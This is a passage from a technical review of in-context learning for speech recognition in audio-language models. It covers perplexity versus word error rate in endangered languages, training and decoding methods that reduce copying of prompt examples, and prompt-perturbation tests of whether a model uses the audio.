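The examples had a large effect on whether answers followed the required format. With full instructions, a single example raised the share of Phi-4-Multimodal's answers in that format from 60.1% to 98.6%. When the prompt no longer stated the format, the models had to infer it from the examples, and some did this much better than others. On the three tasks used in every stage, DeSTA2.5-Audio's share of correctly formatted answers fell from 98.8% to 69.4%, while Phi-4-Multimodal's fell only from 97.8% to 89.6%. Phi-4-Multimodal recovered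 to 96.6% in the audio-only stage, perhaps because the varied wording of the task descriptions had been a distraction.

Piao and colleagues found that accuracy hardly changed with the number of examples as long as the prompt described the task. Their choice of examples probably explains much of the difference from the accent studies. The examples came from a collection of emotional speech separate from the test recordings, so they gave the model little information about the target speaker's voice or vocabulary. Most models also transcribed the test speech with few errors even without examples. Error rates also barely changed when Meng and colleagues tested one random example from another speaker.

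In the audio-only stage, accuracy was lower for most models and tasks when the answers contained no reasoning. To find out which parts of these prompts the models used, Piao and colleagues ran two further tests on Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-Multimodal. In the first, they paired each example recording with the answer to a different one. The models still followed the format, and emotion recognition stayed about as accurate, but transcription became noticeably worse.

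Another experiment used attention knockout, which stops the model from drawing on a chosen part of the prompt in any layer or at any step. For transcription, blocking either the example recordings or their transcripts raised the WER far above its normal level, by similar amounts. For emotion and gender recognition, blocking the example answers reduced accuracy to near zero. Blocking the recordings reduced accuracy less, except that Qwen2.5-Omni could no longer identify the speaker's gender.

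The researchers conclude that models use examples mainly to learn the format and the set of possible answers. This fits emotion recognition, where four labels cover every answer, better than it fits transcription, where both the recordings and the transcripts in the examples mattered.

But the transcription results do not show that the models learned new links between sounds and words. In an audio-only prompt, the match between recordings and transcripts is the only sign that the task is transcription. Shuffling removes that sign by pairing every recording with an unrelated sentence. A model that followed this pattern would write an unrelated sentence for the target too, possibly one from the prompt. The paper plots the error rates but doesn't describe the incorrect transcripts, so it doesn't show whether the models copied.

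### Recognising a task and learning a new one

*AudioICL-Bench* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways examples can help. In task recognition, the examples show the model which of its existing abilities to use. In task learning, the model has to infer a new rule from the examples. The paper attributes most earlier gains from examples in speech recognition to task recognition.

The Russian results in *TICL* fit this reading. One example lowered Phi-4-Multimodal's WER from 123% to 21%, but adding up to three more never brought it below 19%. Since a model cannot learn Russian from one sentence, and Phi-4-Multimodal can write in dozens of languages although its speech training covered only eight, the example may simply have shown it which language to write. The same could be true of Polish and Turkish, where one example also lowered the WER from well over 100% to about 40%.

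Chen and colleagues tested learning separately, using tasks whose rules changed from prompt to prompt. In one, the recording contains two spoken digits with a percussive sound between them. The examples show whether that sound means add, subtract or multiply, and the model has to give the result for new digits. Qwen3-Omni got 34.0% right without examples, no better than guessing the operation, and 99.7% with three examples. The model can therefore learn a new link between a sound and a meaning from a prompt.

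The model's success did not extend to harder combinations. When the expression had two of these sounds and the model had to infer the meaning of both, it got only 10.0% right with five examples. It decoded no words from Morse code, even with the full alphabet in the prompt. All five models in the study had trouble with timing.

To transcribe an unfamiliar language, a model must link many sounds to letters at once, so these results suggest that a few examples would not teach it to do so. The analogy is loose because a real language shares many sounds and spelling patterns with languages the model knows, while the percussive codes were arbitrary, so knowledge from training could not help.

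### Perplexity in three endangered languages

Li and Niehues tested whether examples can teach a model a language it has not encountered. They used Qwen3-Omni and Phi-4-Multimodal on three endangered languages that neither model is likely to have been trained on. The recordings were spontaneous speech in Khinalug (Northeast Caucasian), radio in Kichwa (Quechuan) and read sentences in Mboshi (Bantu). They drew examples from two to four hours of transcribed speech in each language.

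A separate recogniser, fine-tuned on the same language, produced a rough transcript of the target, and the sentences most similar to it were used as the examples. The audio-language models received only the prompt, but the full method still needed hours of transcribed speech and some training.

The main measure was perplexity, which shows how probable the model finds the correct transcript. For a transcript t of n tokens,

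perplexity = exp(−log p(t) / n)

A perplexity of 10 means the model gave the correct tokens a geometric mean probability of 1 in 10, so lower values are better. The table shows Qwen3-Omni's perplexities with zero and ten examples.

| What the prompt contained | Kichwa | Khinalug | Mboshi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target audio, no examples | 24 | 80 | 242 |
| Ten example transcripts, no target audio | 82 | 57 | 40 |
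| Ten example transcripts and the target audio | 4 | 10 | 16 |
| Ten example transcripts with their recordings, and the target audio | 4 | 10 | 10 |

The example transcripts and the target audio each lowered perplexity, and using both lowered it most. Adding more examples usually lowered it further. In Mboshi, perplexity was 9 with 100 example transcripts and the target audio. This gradual improvement looks more like learning about the language's words and spelling than the sudden change in Russian does.

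Adding the example recordings helped Qwen3-Omni most in Mboshi. The recordings mostly helped Phi-4-Multimodal with up to three examples, but raised its perplexity in all three languages with 25 or more. Li and Niehues suggest that the difference comes from training, since Qwen3-Omni learned from much more audio and can process longer recordings.

### How much the target audio contributes

These figures also give the audio gain per token, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the perplexity without the target audio to the perplexity with it. For Qwen3-Omni on Kichwa, this is ln(82/4), or about 3.0. The largest possible gain is the natural logarithm of the perplexity without the target audio, and the last column shows how much of this maximum the model reached with ten example transcripts.

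| Model and language | Perplexity without target audio | Perplexity with target audio | Audio gain per token | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni, Kichwa | 82 | 4 | 3.0 | 69% |
| Qwen3-Omni, Khinalug | 57 | 10 | 1.7 | 43% |
| Qwen3-Omni, Mboshi | 40 | 16 | 0.9 | 25% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal, Kichwa | 424 | 39 | 2.4 | 39% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal, Khinalug | 248 | 154 | 0.5 | 9% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal, Mboshi | 84 | 71 | 0.2 | 4% |

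All six gains are positive, so both models made some use of the audio. For Phi-4-Multimodal in Mboshi, however, the recording made a typical correct token only 18% more probable. The gains are approximate because the published perplexities are rounded. The prompts without target audio also lacked the request to transcribe, so some of the gain may come from that request. Gains per token are also hard to compare between models that split words into tokens differently.

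The gain from the audio shrinks as the prompt gets more examples. For Qwen3-Omni on Khinalug, it was 3.2 with no examples, 1.7 with ten and 1.1 with 100. The example transcripts and the audio supply some of the same information, such as which language to write, so the audio adds less when the prompt already contains many examples. The smaller gain therefore does not mean that the model attended less to the recording.

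Even the larger gains may be too small to prevent copying. With ten examples and the target audio, a 20-token transcript with Qwen3-Omni's perplexity would have a log probability of about −28 in Kichwa, −46 in Khinalug and −55 in Mboshi. If a copied example had a log probability of −5 without the audio, as in the invented case earlier, the audio would have to lower it by about 23, 41 and 50 respectively for the true transcript to be more likely. Li and Niehues did not score the example transcripts as possible outputs, so the actual differences in log probability are unknown.

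### Attention to the examples

Li and Niehues also measured attention weights in Phi-4-Multimodal on Khinalug. These weights show how strongly the model draws on each part of the prompt when it produces a token. Of the attention that went to the examples, 69.5% went to their transcripts with one example and 65.0% with ten. The paper labels these as results for Phi-4-Multimodal, but they match its more detailed figures for a version fine-tuned on prompts with examples in other languages. For the original model, those figures are 63% with one example and 57% with ten.

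The preference for text is even stronger per position, because the transcripts fill only about a third as many positions as the recordings. With ten examples, each position in a transcript received roughly four to six times as much attention as a position in a recording. The target audio's share of the original model's total attention fell from 9.7% with one example to 4.7% with ten.

A model can attend to something without using it. Language models often place much of their attention on a few positions regardless of their content, and here the original model placed at least two-thirds of its attention on the general instructions. Li and Niehues therefore treat attention weights as suggestive evidence, not proof, of what caused the output.

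A follow-up experiment replaced parts of one of the ten examples with the target recording, its correct transcript, or both, then measured the perplexity of the correct transcript. The starting perplexity shows that this test also used the fine-tuned version.

| Change to one of the ten examples | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 68 |
| Target recording inserted, original transcript kept | 67 |
| Correct transcript inserted, original recording kept | 9 |
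| Both inserted | 2 |

The correct transcript became much more probable when it appeared in the prompt, even beside the wrong recording. The decoder could copy the transcript token by token, as induction heads do. Perplexity fell further when the matching recording was in the prompt too, so the model also used the link between the recording and the transcript.

Inserting only the target recording had almost no effect. That prompt paired the right recording with the wrong transcript, which could have encouraged the model to copy the wrong transcript. The perplexity of the correct transcript does not show whether this happened, because the wrong transcript could have become more likely while other texts became less likely.

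### Lower perplexity but worse transcripts

When Li and Niehues let the original models write their own transcripts, the WER was above 100% in every case. Paired examples made it worse in five of the six comparisons.

| Language | Phi-4-Multimodal, no examples | Phi-4-Multimodal, paired examples | Qwen3-Omni, no examples | Qwen3-Omni, paired examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khinalug | 138.6% | 127.6% | 108.8% | 532.4% |
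| Kichwa | 143.7% | 170.0% | 113.7% | 165.0% |
| Mboshi | 117.8% | 144.9% | 104.2% | 112.9% |

The contrast between perplexity and WER is greatest for Qwen3-Omni on Khinalug. Two or more paired examples lowered perplexity from 80 to 13 or less, but paired examples raised WER almost fivefold. Li and Niehues write that lower perplexity generally went with lower WER in the systems they compared, but that is not true of the transcripts in this table.

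The two measures differ in the text the model continues from. To compute perplexity, the researchers supplied the correct transcript and recorded the probability of each token given the correct tokens before it, which is called teacher forcing. Suppose the speaker says "the boat left at dawn" and the model's own first word would be "my", copied from an example. In the perplexity calculation, the model still receives "the" before predicting "boat". When it writes freely, it continues from "my" and may copy the rest of the example.

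Perplexity also averages over the whole transcript, so a single serious error has little effect on it. If the probability of the first token falls from 50% to 1%, the perplexity of a 20-token transcript rises by only 22%. In free transcription, the same change could lead the model to write a different sentence. Perplexity can also be low when the model would make many errors. If half the correct tokens have a probability near 1 and the other half have 1 in 16, the perplexity is 4, the same as Qwen3-Omni's in Kichwa, but the model might get half the tokens wrong.

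Perplexity measures how well the model predicts the correct transcript and does not compare that transcript with other texts. Examples can raise the probability of the correct Khinalug transcript but raise the probability of a copied example even more. They can also make the model write too much, which perplexity does little to reveal. A WER of 532% means the model inserted at least 4.3 words for every word the speaker said.

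Li and Niehues do not say what the failed transcripts contained. Copying one example of about the same length as the target would usually give a WER near 100%, so it cannot explain the Khinalug average. Several examples joined together, a repetition loop or a long comment could explain it. The lower rates, between 113% and 170%, could come from copied examples, invented sentences or text in another language.

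A similar gap appeared in an earlier experiment in which the language model received no audio. Li and Niehues (2025), in *In-context Language Learning for Endangered Languages in Speech Recognition*, gave the text model Llama-3-8B example sentences and asked it to choose one of a recogniser's candidate transcripts. Its answers had a WER of 45.2% with 10 Khinalug examples and 65.4% with 50. Yet when the researchers chose the examples separately for each recording, the perplexity of the correct transcripts fell from 56 to 36 over the same range.

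The recogniser's first choice had a WER of 42.1%. Candidates from the same recogniser usually differ in only a few words, so the model's WER of 65.4% suggests that it often wrote something that was not on the list. When the researchers instead took the candidate to which the model assigned the highest probability, the WER was 42.3%. The difference between scoring a text and writing one therefore does not depend on audio input.

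Both audio-language models in the 2026 study have newer competitors. One of them, Qwen3-Omni, has had two successors, and no published study appears to have repeated the experiment on either. A later release does not guarantee better transcripts. On FLEURS, a multilingual test, *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) reports an error rate of 9.3% for its Flash version, against 7.2% for the earlier Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus.

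### Choosing among another recogniser's transcripts

Because the models scored transcripts better than they wrote them, Li and Niehues used them to choose among transcripts from another system. They fine-tuned MMS, a multilingual speech recogniser, on each language and had it produce ten candidates for every recording. They added each candidate's MMS score to its log probability from a language model given the examples, and kept the candidate with the highest total. This prevents the audio-language model from copying an example unless MMS has proposed the same sentence.

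The table compares the WER after selection by different models. The n-gram model, trained on text in the target language, estimates how likely a word is from the few words before it.

| System | Khinalug | Kichwa | Mboshi |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMS alone | 42.1% | 17.3% | 31.4% |
| MMS with Qwen3-Omni | 40.7% | 17.2% | 30.0% |
| MMS with Llama, which received text only | 41.9% | 17.0% | 30.2% |
| MMS with an n-gram model | 39.6% | 17.7% | 30.6% |
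| Best of the ten candidates | 36.5% | 12.4% | 22.1% |

The last row shows the lowest error rate that any selection method could reach with these candidates. Qwen3-Omni achieved a quarter of the possible improvement in Khinalug, 15% in Mboshi and almost none in Kichwa. The paper says that audio-language models did better than Llama in all three languages, but Qwen3-Omni did not in Kichwa, where its audio gain had been largest. A large gain for the correct transcript apparently helps little when the candidates sound alike, because the recording raises the probability of all of them.

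Selection is also limited to the transcripts MMS produces. When the n-gram model was applied during MMS decoding, instead of being used to choose among finished transcripts, the WER fell to 34.2% in Khinalug, 15.4% in Kichwa and 27.3% in Mboshi. The Khinalug WER is lower than always choosing the best of the ten candidates would give, so decoding with the n-gram model must have produced correct words that were missing from the list.

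## Training and decoding methods that reduce copying

Researchers have trained models on prompts that contain examples, rewarded them for using examples well, and changed how the software chooses each token. They have judged these methods almost entirely by error rates. Error rates fall when a model copies less, but also when it spells better or uses the right script, so a lower rate doesn't show that copying has decreased.

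### Training Whisper with one example

Even with examples in the prompt, Whisper makes far more errors in languages it doesn't support than in those it does. In *SMILE*, Hsu and Lee (2024) trained Whisper to make better use of examples. At each training step, they joined two recordings in the same language, put the first recording's transcript in the decoder's prompt, and had the decoder write the second transcript. They computed the loss only on that second transcript.

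Training took 300 steps, used only the 89 languages in the collection that Whisper supports, and updated 1.38% of the model's parameters. Hsu and Lee then tested the model on 54 unsupported languages. For each target, they chose the example whose recording had encoder vectors most similar to the target's, excluding the target itself.

| System | Supported languages, CER | Unsupported languages, CER | Unsupported languages, WER |
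|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper without examples | 37.4% | 86.6% | 127.6% |
| Whisper with examples, no further training | 25.8% | 70.3% | 99.9% |
| SMILE | 24.9% | 54.3% | 87.7% |
| SMILE trained on the unsupported languages | 24.7% | 44.4% | 82.0% |

On average, the training made examples more useful in languages it had not included, though the model still got most words wrong. The averages leave out the three languages with the worst results. The paper reports that the model fell into repetition loops on long recordings in Georgian, Sinhala, Dhivehi and Norwegian.

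In the unsupported languages, almost all of the benefit came from the example's transcript. Removing the example's recording left the character error rate (CER) about the same, at 54.7%. Removing the transcript raised it to 75.1%, and the model then wrote mostly Latin letters for languages with non-Latin scripts, so the transcript helped it choose the script. Hsu and Lee did not check how often the output repeated the example's transcript.

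### Omnilingual ASR's zero-shot model

Keren and colleagues applied the same idea on a much larger scale. They call their model zero-shot because it needs no training in the target language, although its prompt contains examples. Each training prompt holds several recordings from one language, each followed by its transcript, and then a target recording for the model to transcribe. Special tokens mark the start and end of the set of examples, each example and each transcript.

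The model was tested on 32 languages left out of training, half of them high-resource and half low-resource. The prompt examples were chosen at random from the same collection as the target.

| Model | Examples in the prompt | CER on the 32 languages |
|---|---|---|
| CTC recogniser | 0 | 26.3% |
| Recogniser with a language-model decoder | 0 | 31.0% |
| The same design, trained with examples | 5 | 17.6% |
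| The same design, trained with examples | 10 | 14.4% |

Much of the gain depended on training the encoder as well. In one version with five examples, Keren and colleagues got a CER of 19.3% when they trained the encoder and 26.5% when they kept it fixed, which was no better than the CTC recogniser. This fits the earlier point that examples in the prompt can't correct a poor representation of the target audio.

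Training with examples had mixed effects on languages the model could already transcribe. With ten examples, the CER rose from 2.9% to 4.3% on one large collection and fell from 15.5% to 10.3% on Common Voice. The researchers attribute the improvement to fewer transcripts in the wrong script or language.

They trained a second model, with five examples and a different set of 32 excluded languages, to compare ways of choosing the examples. The table gives its error rates on three collections.

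| Examples in the prompt | MMS-lab | FLEURS | Common Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.9% | 24.4% | 18.6% |
| Recordings that sound similar to the target | 17.4% | 24.0% | 18.5% |
| Recordings similar in meaning to the target | 15.9% | 23.5% | 17.5% |
| Transcripts worded like the correct one | 15.3% | 23.1% | 16.1% |
| The target and its correct transcript, five times | 11.6% | 16.4% | 9.8% |

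The last row is the most informative about copying because the prompt contained the answer five times, yet the model still got 10% to 16% of characters wrong. In a sample of English, which was one of the excluded languages, it wrote "encouriges" and "extracuricular" although the correct spellings were in the prompt. A model that copied its examples indiscriminately would have made almost no errors. The models in a similar test by Meng and colleagues made very few errors, but all of them had learned English.

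This result makes wholesale copying less likely, but Keren and colleagues did not measure how often the model copies an incorrect example.

### Why this training should discourage copying

Training with examples reduces the loss −log p(t | a, C), where t is the true transcript, a the target audio and C the examples. Suppose the model gives probability q to a copied example that differs from t. At most 1 − q remains for the true transcript, so

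loss ≥ −log(1 − q)

The loss is at least 0.7 if the copy has a probability of 50%, 2.3 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. Training can lower the loss only by moving probability away from the copy. Ordinary training on text tends to make copying more likely, since Şahin and colleagues found that copying from an earlier match predicts almost a third of the tokens.

Most of this penalty falls on the first word, because training uses teacher forcing. If the correct first word is "the" but the model assigns a 90% probability to "my", the first word of an example, then "the" has a probability of at most 10% and a loss of at least 2.3. The model then receives "the" instead of its own prediction. Since "the" doesn't match the example, the model is less likely to continue copying. Training in this way should make a model less likely to start copying, but it doesn't teach the model to stop once it has started.

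The choice of prompt examples during training matters too. If the target's transcript is also in the prompt, copying it lowers the loss. Examples worded like the target also reward copying, but less, because only the shared phrases can be copied correctly. Unrelated examples penalise copying most clearly, but if every example were unrelated, the model could reach a low loss by ignoring them all. A mixture of related and unrelated examples should therefore work best, though neither SMILE nor Omnilingual ASR tested this by measuring a copy rate.

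### MetaSICL and the Swahili collapse

In *MetaSICL*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two general audio-language models, Qwen2.5-Omni and MiMo-Audio, to use prompt examples. They trained the models on English transcription and on speech translation between widely spoken languages, using TICL's method to choose examples with similar wording. On scripted children's speech, Qwen2.5-Omni's word error rate (WER) with examples fell from 27.9% to 22.0%.

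The gain did not carry over to Swahili and Nepali, where the trained model had a higher CER than the original model when both were given three examples (see table). Zheng and colleagues then trained on a few hundred recordings in each language, using either ordinary fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In their reinforcement learning method, GRPO, the model writes several transcripts for the same prompt and a formula gives each one a reward. Training then makes transcripts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

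| Training of Qwen2.5-Omni | Examples in the prompt | Swahili CER | Nepali CER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 52.9% | 70.7% |
| None | 3 | 47.7% | 69.5% |
| MetaSICL | 3 | 51.9% | 70.3% |
| Fine-tuning with examples | 3 | 35.6% | 64.0% |
| Reinforcement learning without examples | 0 | 27.6% | 59.9% |
| Reinforcement learning with examples | 3 | 92.9% | 60.4% |
| MetaSICL, then reinforcement learning with examples | 3 | 25.6% | 58.5% |

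In principle, reinforcement learning deals with copying more directly than fine-tuning does. For each prompt, the model writes a group of whole transcripts itself, so a copied example can appear among them and receive a low reward. But if every transcript in the group is the same copy, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

Zheng and colleagues do not say whether copying caused the 92.9% error rate in Swahili. They say only that training without the MetaSICL warm-up "destabilizes and collapses", and they do not describe the outputs. Empty transcripts, repetition loops, a stock phrase or copied examples could all produce an error rate this high. The same procedure worked in Nepali, and each figure comes from a single training run, so the collapse may not recur.

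The best recipe also gains little from the examples. Its CER averaged 60.4% across five languages with three examples and 62.2% with none, compared with 70.1% for the original model with three examples. Most of the improvement came from training on the target language.

### Rewarding similarity to an example

*FSA-GRPO* uses the same kind of reinforcement learning but trains only on English. Each of its 2,000 training prompts contains a target recording and three examples with similar wording. The model writes eight transcripts for each prompt, and each transcript receives two rewards.

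The first reward is for accuracy:

r₁ = max(0, 1 − WER)

The second is for similarity to the examples. A separate model turns the output and each example transcript into vectors that represent their meaning. The similarity s is the cosine similarity between the output and the closest example, which is 1 for an exact copy. The reward rises from 0 to 1 between a lower threshold L and an upper threshold H:

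r₂ = (s − L) / (H − L), with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1

By default, L and H are the 25th and 50th percentiles of the group's similarity scores. The total reward is r₁ + 0.04 × r₂.

The two aims conflict because the second reward encourages the model to use its examples, and the output most similar to an example is a copy of it. Without the upper threshold H, an exact copy would receive a higher reward than any other output. The threshold removes that advantage over other transcripts with similarity at or above H, but a copy still receives the full 0.04.

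When the model can transcribe some of the speech, the first reward outweighs this. A copied example with a WER of 100% or more earns 0.04 in total, while a poor transcript with a WER of 60% earns at least 0.40.

The balance could fail in a language the model can't transcribe at all. If all eight transcripts have a WER of 100% or more, r₁ is zero for each and only the similarity reward differs. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation, which cancels the factor of 0.04 and leaves the similarity reward as the entire training signal. Copies are among the outputs it favours. The English training data probably made such groups uncommon, but anyone using this recipe directly on a low-resource language would need to check for them.

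In tests on children's speech, a weight of 0.04 for the similarity reward gave the lowest WER. Removing the reward or doubling its weight made results worse. Higher thresholds also made results worse, which the paper attributes to too few outputs earning the reward, not to copying. The paper presents the cap as a guard against copying but does not measure copying with and without it.

### What happens when the examples do not match

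*FSA-GRPO* tests how a model performs with less helpful examples. The target recordings were scripted sentences spoken by children. The examples came from the same collection, chosen by wording or at random, or from a different collection of children's speech. The trained model was more accurate with examples than without them in all three conditions. Each of the models fine-tuned directly on transcription did worse with examples than without them in at least one of the mismatched conditions.

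The researchers conclude that the model uses informative examples and otherwise relies on its own transcription. This result is consistent with less copying, but also with fewer errors of other kinds. The researchers also capped each clip's WER at 100%.

The model was then tested on 57 languages from FLEURS, and the table shows some of the character error rates.

| Language | Original model, no examples | Original model, three examples | After FSA-GRPO, no examples | After FSA-GRPO, three examples |
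|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 52.6% | 47.5% | 38.6% | 33.8% |
| Welsh | 77.2% | 77.8% | 69.4% | 66.3% |
| Gujarati | 81.5% | 76.1% | 81.4% | 73.6% |
| Lao | 98.4% | 82.7% | 98.0% | 81.8% |
| Serbian | 69.7% | 81.7% | 61.1% | 77.9% |
| Mandarin | 15.8% | 73.7% | 14.6% | 81.1% |
| Cantonese | 41.6% | 73.3% | 40.5% | 82.8% |

Examples raised the original model's CER in 14 of the 57 languages. After training, they did so in only three: Serbian, Mandarin and Cantonese. In Mandarin and Cantonese, the CER with examples was higher than before training. The paper does not explain these results. The model may have copied the examples, or the examples may have led it to use a script or spacing that differed from the reference transcripts. Reading a few dozen outputs would probably show which happened.

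Much of the improvement elsewhere has little to do with examples. In Swahili, three examples lowered the CER by about five points both before and after training, and the rest of the gain appeared without any examples. English training made examples only modestly more useful across the 15 languages other than Cantonese in the two lowest resource classes, where they lowered the CER by an average of 4.3 points before training and 6.0 points after it.

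### Training with missing or wrong context

A model can also learn to rely less on its prompt if the prompt is sometimes empty or wrong during training. *From Oracle to Noisy Context* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on English talks, where the prompt contained the transcripts of the preceding sentences. Developers usually train with correct transcripts, but in ordinary use the transcripts come from the model itself and contain errors.

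The researchers replaced the correct history with Whisper transcripts, which contain realistic mistakes. They also used context dropout, removing the history from a random half of the training prompts so that the model had to transcribe those recordings from the audio alone. Finally, they applied direct preference optimisation (DPO) to training recordings where the model's WER was above 20%. For each of these recordings, DPO trained the model to favour the correct transcript over its own faulty one more strongly than it did before.

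The researchers tested the result by replacing the history with unrelated text from other talks. The table gives the WER with two preceding sentences in the prompt.

| Training | Model's own history | Unrelated history |
|---|---|---|
| Correct history, with dropout | 5.6% | 9.2% |
| Whisper's history, no dropout | 8.2% | 10.4% |
| Whisper's history, with dropout | 5.5% | 7.9% |
| Whisper's history, with dropout, then DPO | 5.2% | 5.6% |

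DPO made the model much less sensitive to unrelated text. If the faulty text in a training pair is a copied example c, DPO also increases the difference log p(t | a, C) − log p(c | a, C), which must be positive for the true transcript t to be more probable than the copy. Guo and colleagues selected faulty texts by error rate, so the share of copies among them is unknown, but a developer could build the training pairs from copied examples.

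DPO can also change the model too much. Applying its changes at a quarter of their full strength gave good results, but at five-eighths the WER was above 50%.

Dropout mattered most with long histories. With five preceding sentences and no dropout, the WER was 135.6% when the history was the model's own output and 10.7% when it was unrelated text. Dropout lowered the WER with the model's own output to 8.5%. Since unrelated text did much less harm, the model's own outputs probably caused the failure. A faulty transcript could enter the history and lead to another. Repeated or copied sentences would spread this way, but the paper does not describe the outputs. Few-shot prompting would carry the same risk if a user added the model's unchecked transcripts to the pool of examples.

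All of this evidence comes from English and text-only prompts. The method also differs from the leakage mitigations that Züfle and Niehues tested, which concerned single words that sound alike.

### Subtracting the score without the audio

Contrastive decoding needs no training. The software runs the model twice at each step, once normally and once with the audio removed or altered, and subtracts part of the second score from the first. *Reducing Object Hallucination in Large Audio-Language Models via Audio-Aware Decoding* (2025) introduced the method for audio-language models. *TAD* (2026) replaces the recording with silence of the same length and gives each possible token the score

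(1 + α) × score with audio − α × score with silence

where α sets the strength of the correction. The formula can be rearranged as the score with audio plus α times the difference between the two scores. That difference is the token's audio gain, apart from a constant that is the same for every token. Contrastive decoding therefore gives extra weight to audio gain, which is what a copied example should lack.

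In the invented case from earlier, the copy had a final score of −5 and an audio gain of 0, while the true transcript had a final score of −20 and a gain of 20. With α = 1, the adjusted totals are −5 for the copy and 0 for the true transcript. The true transcript scores higher for any α above 0.75. For this to work in few-shot transcription, the second run has to keep the examples and remove only the target audio. If the examples were removed too, the copy would be unlikely in the second run, and the subtraction would leave it with a high score.

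The method has two weaknesses in a low-resource language. If the model decodes almost nothing from the recording, the audio barely raises the probability of the true transcript, leaving little for the method to amplify. Subtraction can also remove useful knowledge, because the prompt examples make correct words more likely too. Suppose the correct word has a probability of 60% with audio and 50% without, and a wrong word has 30% with audio and 5% without. With α = 1, the correct word scores 0.6² / 0.5 = 0.72 and the wrong word scores 0.3² / 0.05 = 1.8, so the method picks the wrong word.

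Speech recognition has long used related subtractions for another purpose, which is to help a recogniser adapt to a new subject. *Merging the Knowledge of LLMs for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) describes two of them. The density ratio method subtracts the score of a language model trained on the original type of text, and internal language model estimation subtracts the recogniser's own estimate of how likely a text is. A different language model can then be used in place of what was subtracted.

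Evidence from audio-language models comes mainly from questions about sounds. *Audio-Aware Decoding* and *TAD* address models that report sounds absent from the recording, which is a different failure from copying a transcript. *Adaptive Perturbation Selection for Contrastive Audio Decoding* (2026) found that the best way to alter the audio depends on the task and the recording. Choosing the alteration separately for each input raised Qwen2-Audio's accuracy by 4.3% on questions about whether a sound was present.

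Some versions of contrastive decoding apply the correction only when the model is uncertain, as *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (2026) describes. These versions would probably do little to reduce copying. The model may be uncertain about the first word, but once it has begun to copy, it usually gives each further word a high probability, so the correction would stay off.

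Having the model choose among another recogniser's transcripts, as Li and Niehues did, restricts copying more strictly.

### Changing the order of the prompt

The most direct evidence on reducing copying comes from changing the prompt, without further training. Phi-4-Multimodal had copied its examples when transcribing English meetings, but it did not do so when Meng and colleagues put all the recordings before the transcripts in the prompt.

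They suggest that continuing a partly finished transcript is an ordinary transcription task, while the usual layout also requires the model to follow the instructions and the alternation of recordings and transcripts. They did not report copy rates for either layout. They blocked the end-of-answer token at the first step in both, so blocking it was not enough on its own to prevent the copying.

Putting the recordings first helped one model and slightly hurt another. On sentences read by non-native speakers, with four similar examples, it lowered Phi-4-Multimodal's WER from 5.9% to 5.4% but raised Qwen2.5-Omni's from 4.2% to 4.5%. The joined recording also has to stay within the length a model can handle. When the researchers inserted a long silence between the example and the target, Phi-4-Multimodal stopped benefiting from the example beyond a certain length. The recordings-first layout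 hasn't been tested for copying in low-resource languages, so a user would have to compare both orders on the same recordings.

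## Tests of whether a model is using the audio

To test whether a model is using the audio, researchers can change one part of the prompt, keep everything else fixed and compare the outputs. The model is using the audio if the transcript follows the target audio, but it may be copying if the transcript follows the examples. This test is more direct than measuring error rates, which cannot show whether a new prompt layout or training method has reduced copying.

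### Six changes to the prompt

The table describes the two extremes. Many models will fall between them, or copy on some recordings and not on others.

| Test | What changes | What stays fixed | Output of a model that uses the audio | Output of a model that copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the target audio | The target becomes a recording of a different sentence | Instruction, examples | The new sentence | An example, perhaps a different one |
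| Remove the speech | The target becomes silence or noise | Instruction, examples | Nothing, or a remark that there is no speech | An example |
| Swap the examples | Other pairs in the same language replace them | Instruction, target audio | Almost the same transcript | One of the new examples |
| Remove the examples | The prompt becomes zero-shot | Instruction, target audio | The same sentence, perhaps with more errors | Some other text |
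| Plant a marker word | An invented word replaces a real one in an example | Instruction, target audio, other examples | A transcript without the marker | The example, usually with the marker |
| Include the answer | The target recording and its transcript replace one example | Instruction, target audio, other examples | The correct transcript | The correct transcript, or one of the other examples |

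A tester who changes the target audio has to compare the outputs with the prompt examples as well as with each other, because a model may use the audio only to choose which example to repeat. Its output could then change from "my sister sells fish every Friday" to "we planted maize behind our house" even though both sentences are copied from the prompt.

Swapping the examples can also change the transcript from a model that uses the audio, because the examples show it how to spell. It may spell a few words differently after the swap, but it should still write the sentence the speaker said.

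Removing the examples gives weaker evidence because it also changes the prompt's length and layout. A change in the output also doesn't show that the examples helped the model use the audio. Li, Dong and Vesal (2026), in *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?*, asked seven models whether people reading neutral sentences aloud were in pain. Given 20 labelled examples from the same speaker, Gemini 3.5 Flash answered "pain" 66% of the time, up from under 1%. The increase was the same for recordings with and without pain, so accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing.

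A marker word gives clearer evidence. Suppose a tester changes an example to "my sister sells velmoro every Friday". The speaker in the target audio doesn't say "velmoro", and the model is very unlikely to have learned it in training, so if the word appears in the output, the model almost certainly copied it from the prompt. If the marker is absent, the model may still have copied the rest of the sentence and replaced the strange word. The tester should also record the altered sentence so that the example's audio matches its text, because mismatched pairs can harm transcription by themselves, as Piao and colleagues found when they shuffled the pairings. A marker should sound like nothing in the target audio, unlike the sound-alike words that Züfle and Niehues used.

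Including the target recording and its transcript among the prompt examples is a positive control, a case in which copying is correct. Keren and colleagues put this pair in all five example positions, so their model had no wrong example to choose. A tester can learn more by putting the pair in only one position and varying which one. A model that copies an example at random will then be correct about a fifth of the time. A model that always copies the last example will be correct only when the pair comes last, while one that matches the recordings should be correct wherever the pair is.

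### Silence and unrelated recordings

Some models invent speech when given silent audio. *MECAT* (2025) lists various models' descriptions of the speech in two silent clips. Qwen2.5-Omni reported someone saying "I'm going to go ahead and do that" in one of them, while Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly reported no speech in either. Speech invented for a silent clip is therefore evidence of copying only if it matches a prompt example.

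A model that always reports silence would pass this test without using the audio. *When Vision Speaks for Sound* (2026), which covers models that process video, therefore measures both how often a model describes sounds in a muted video and how often it reports silence in an untouched one. A transcription test can guard against this problem by counting empty outputs on normal recordings.

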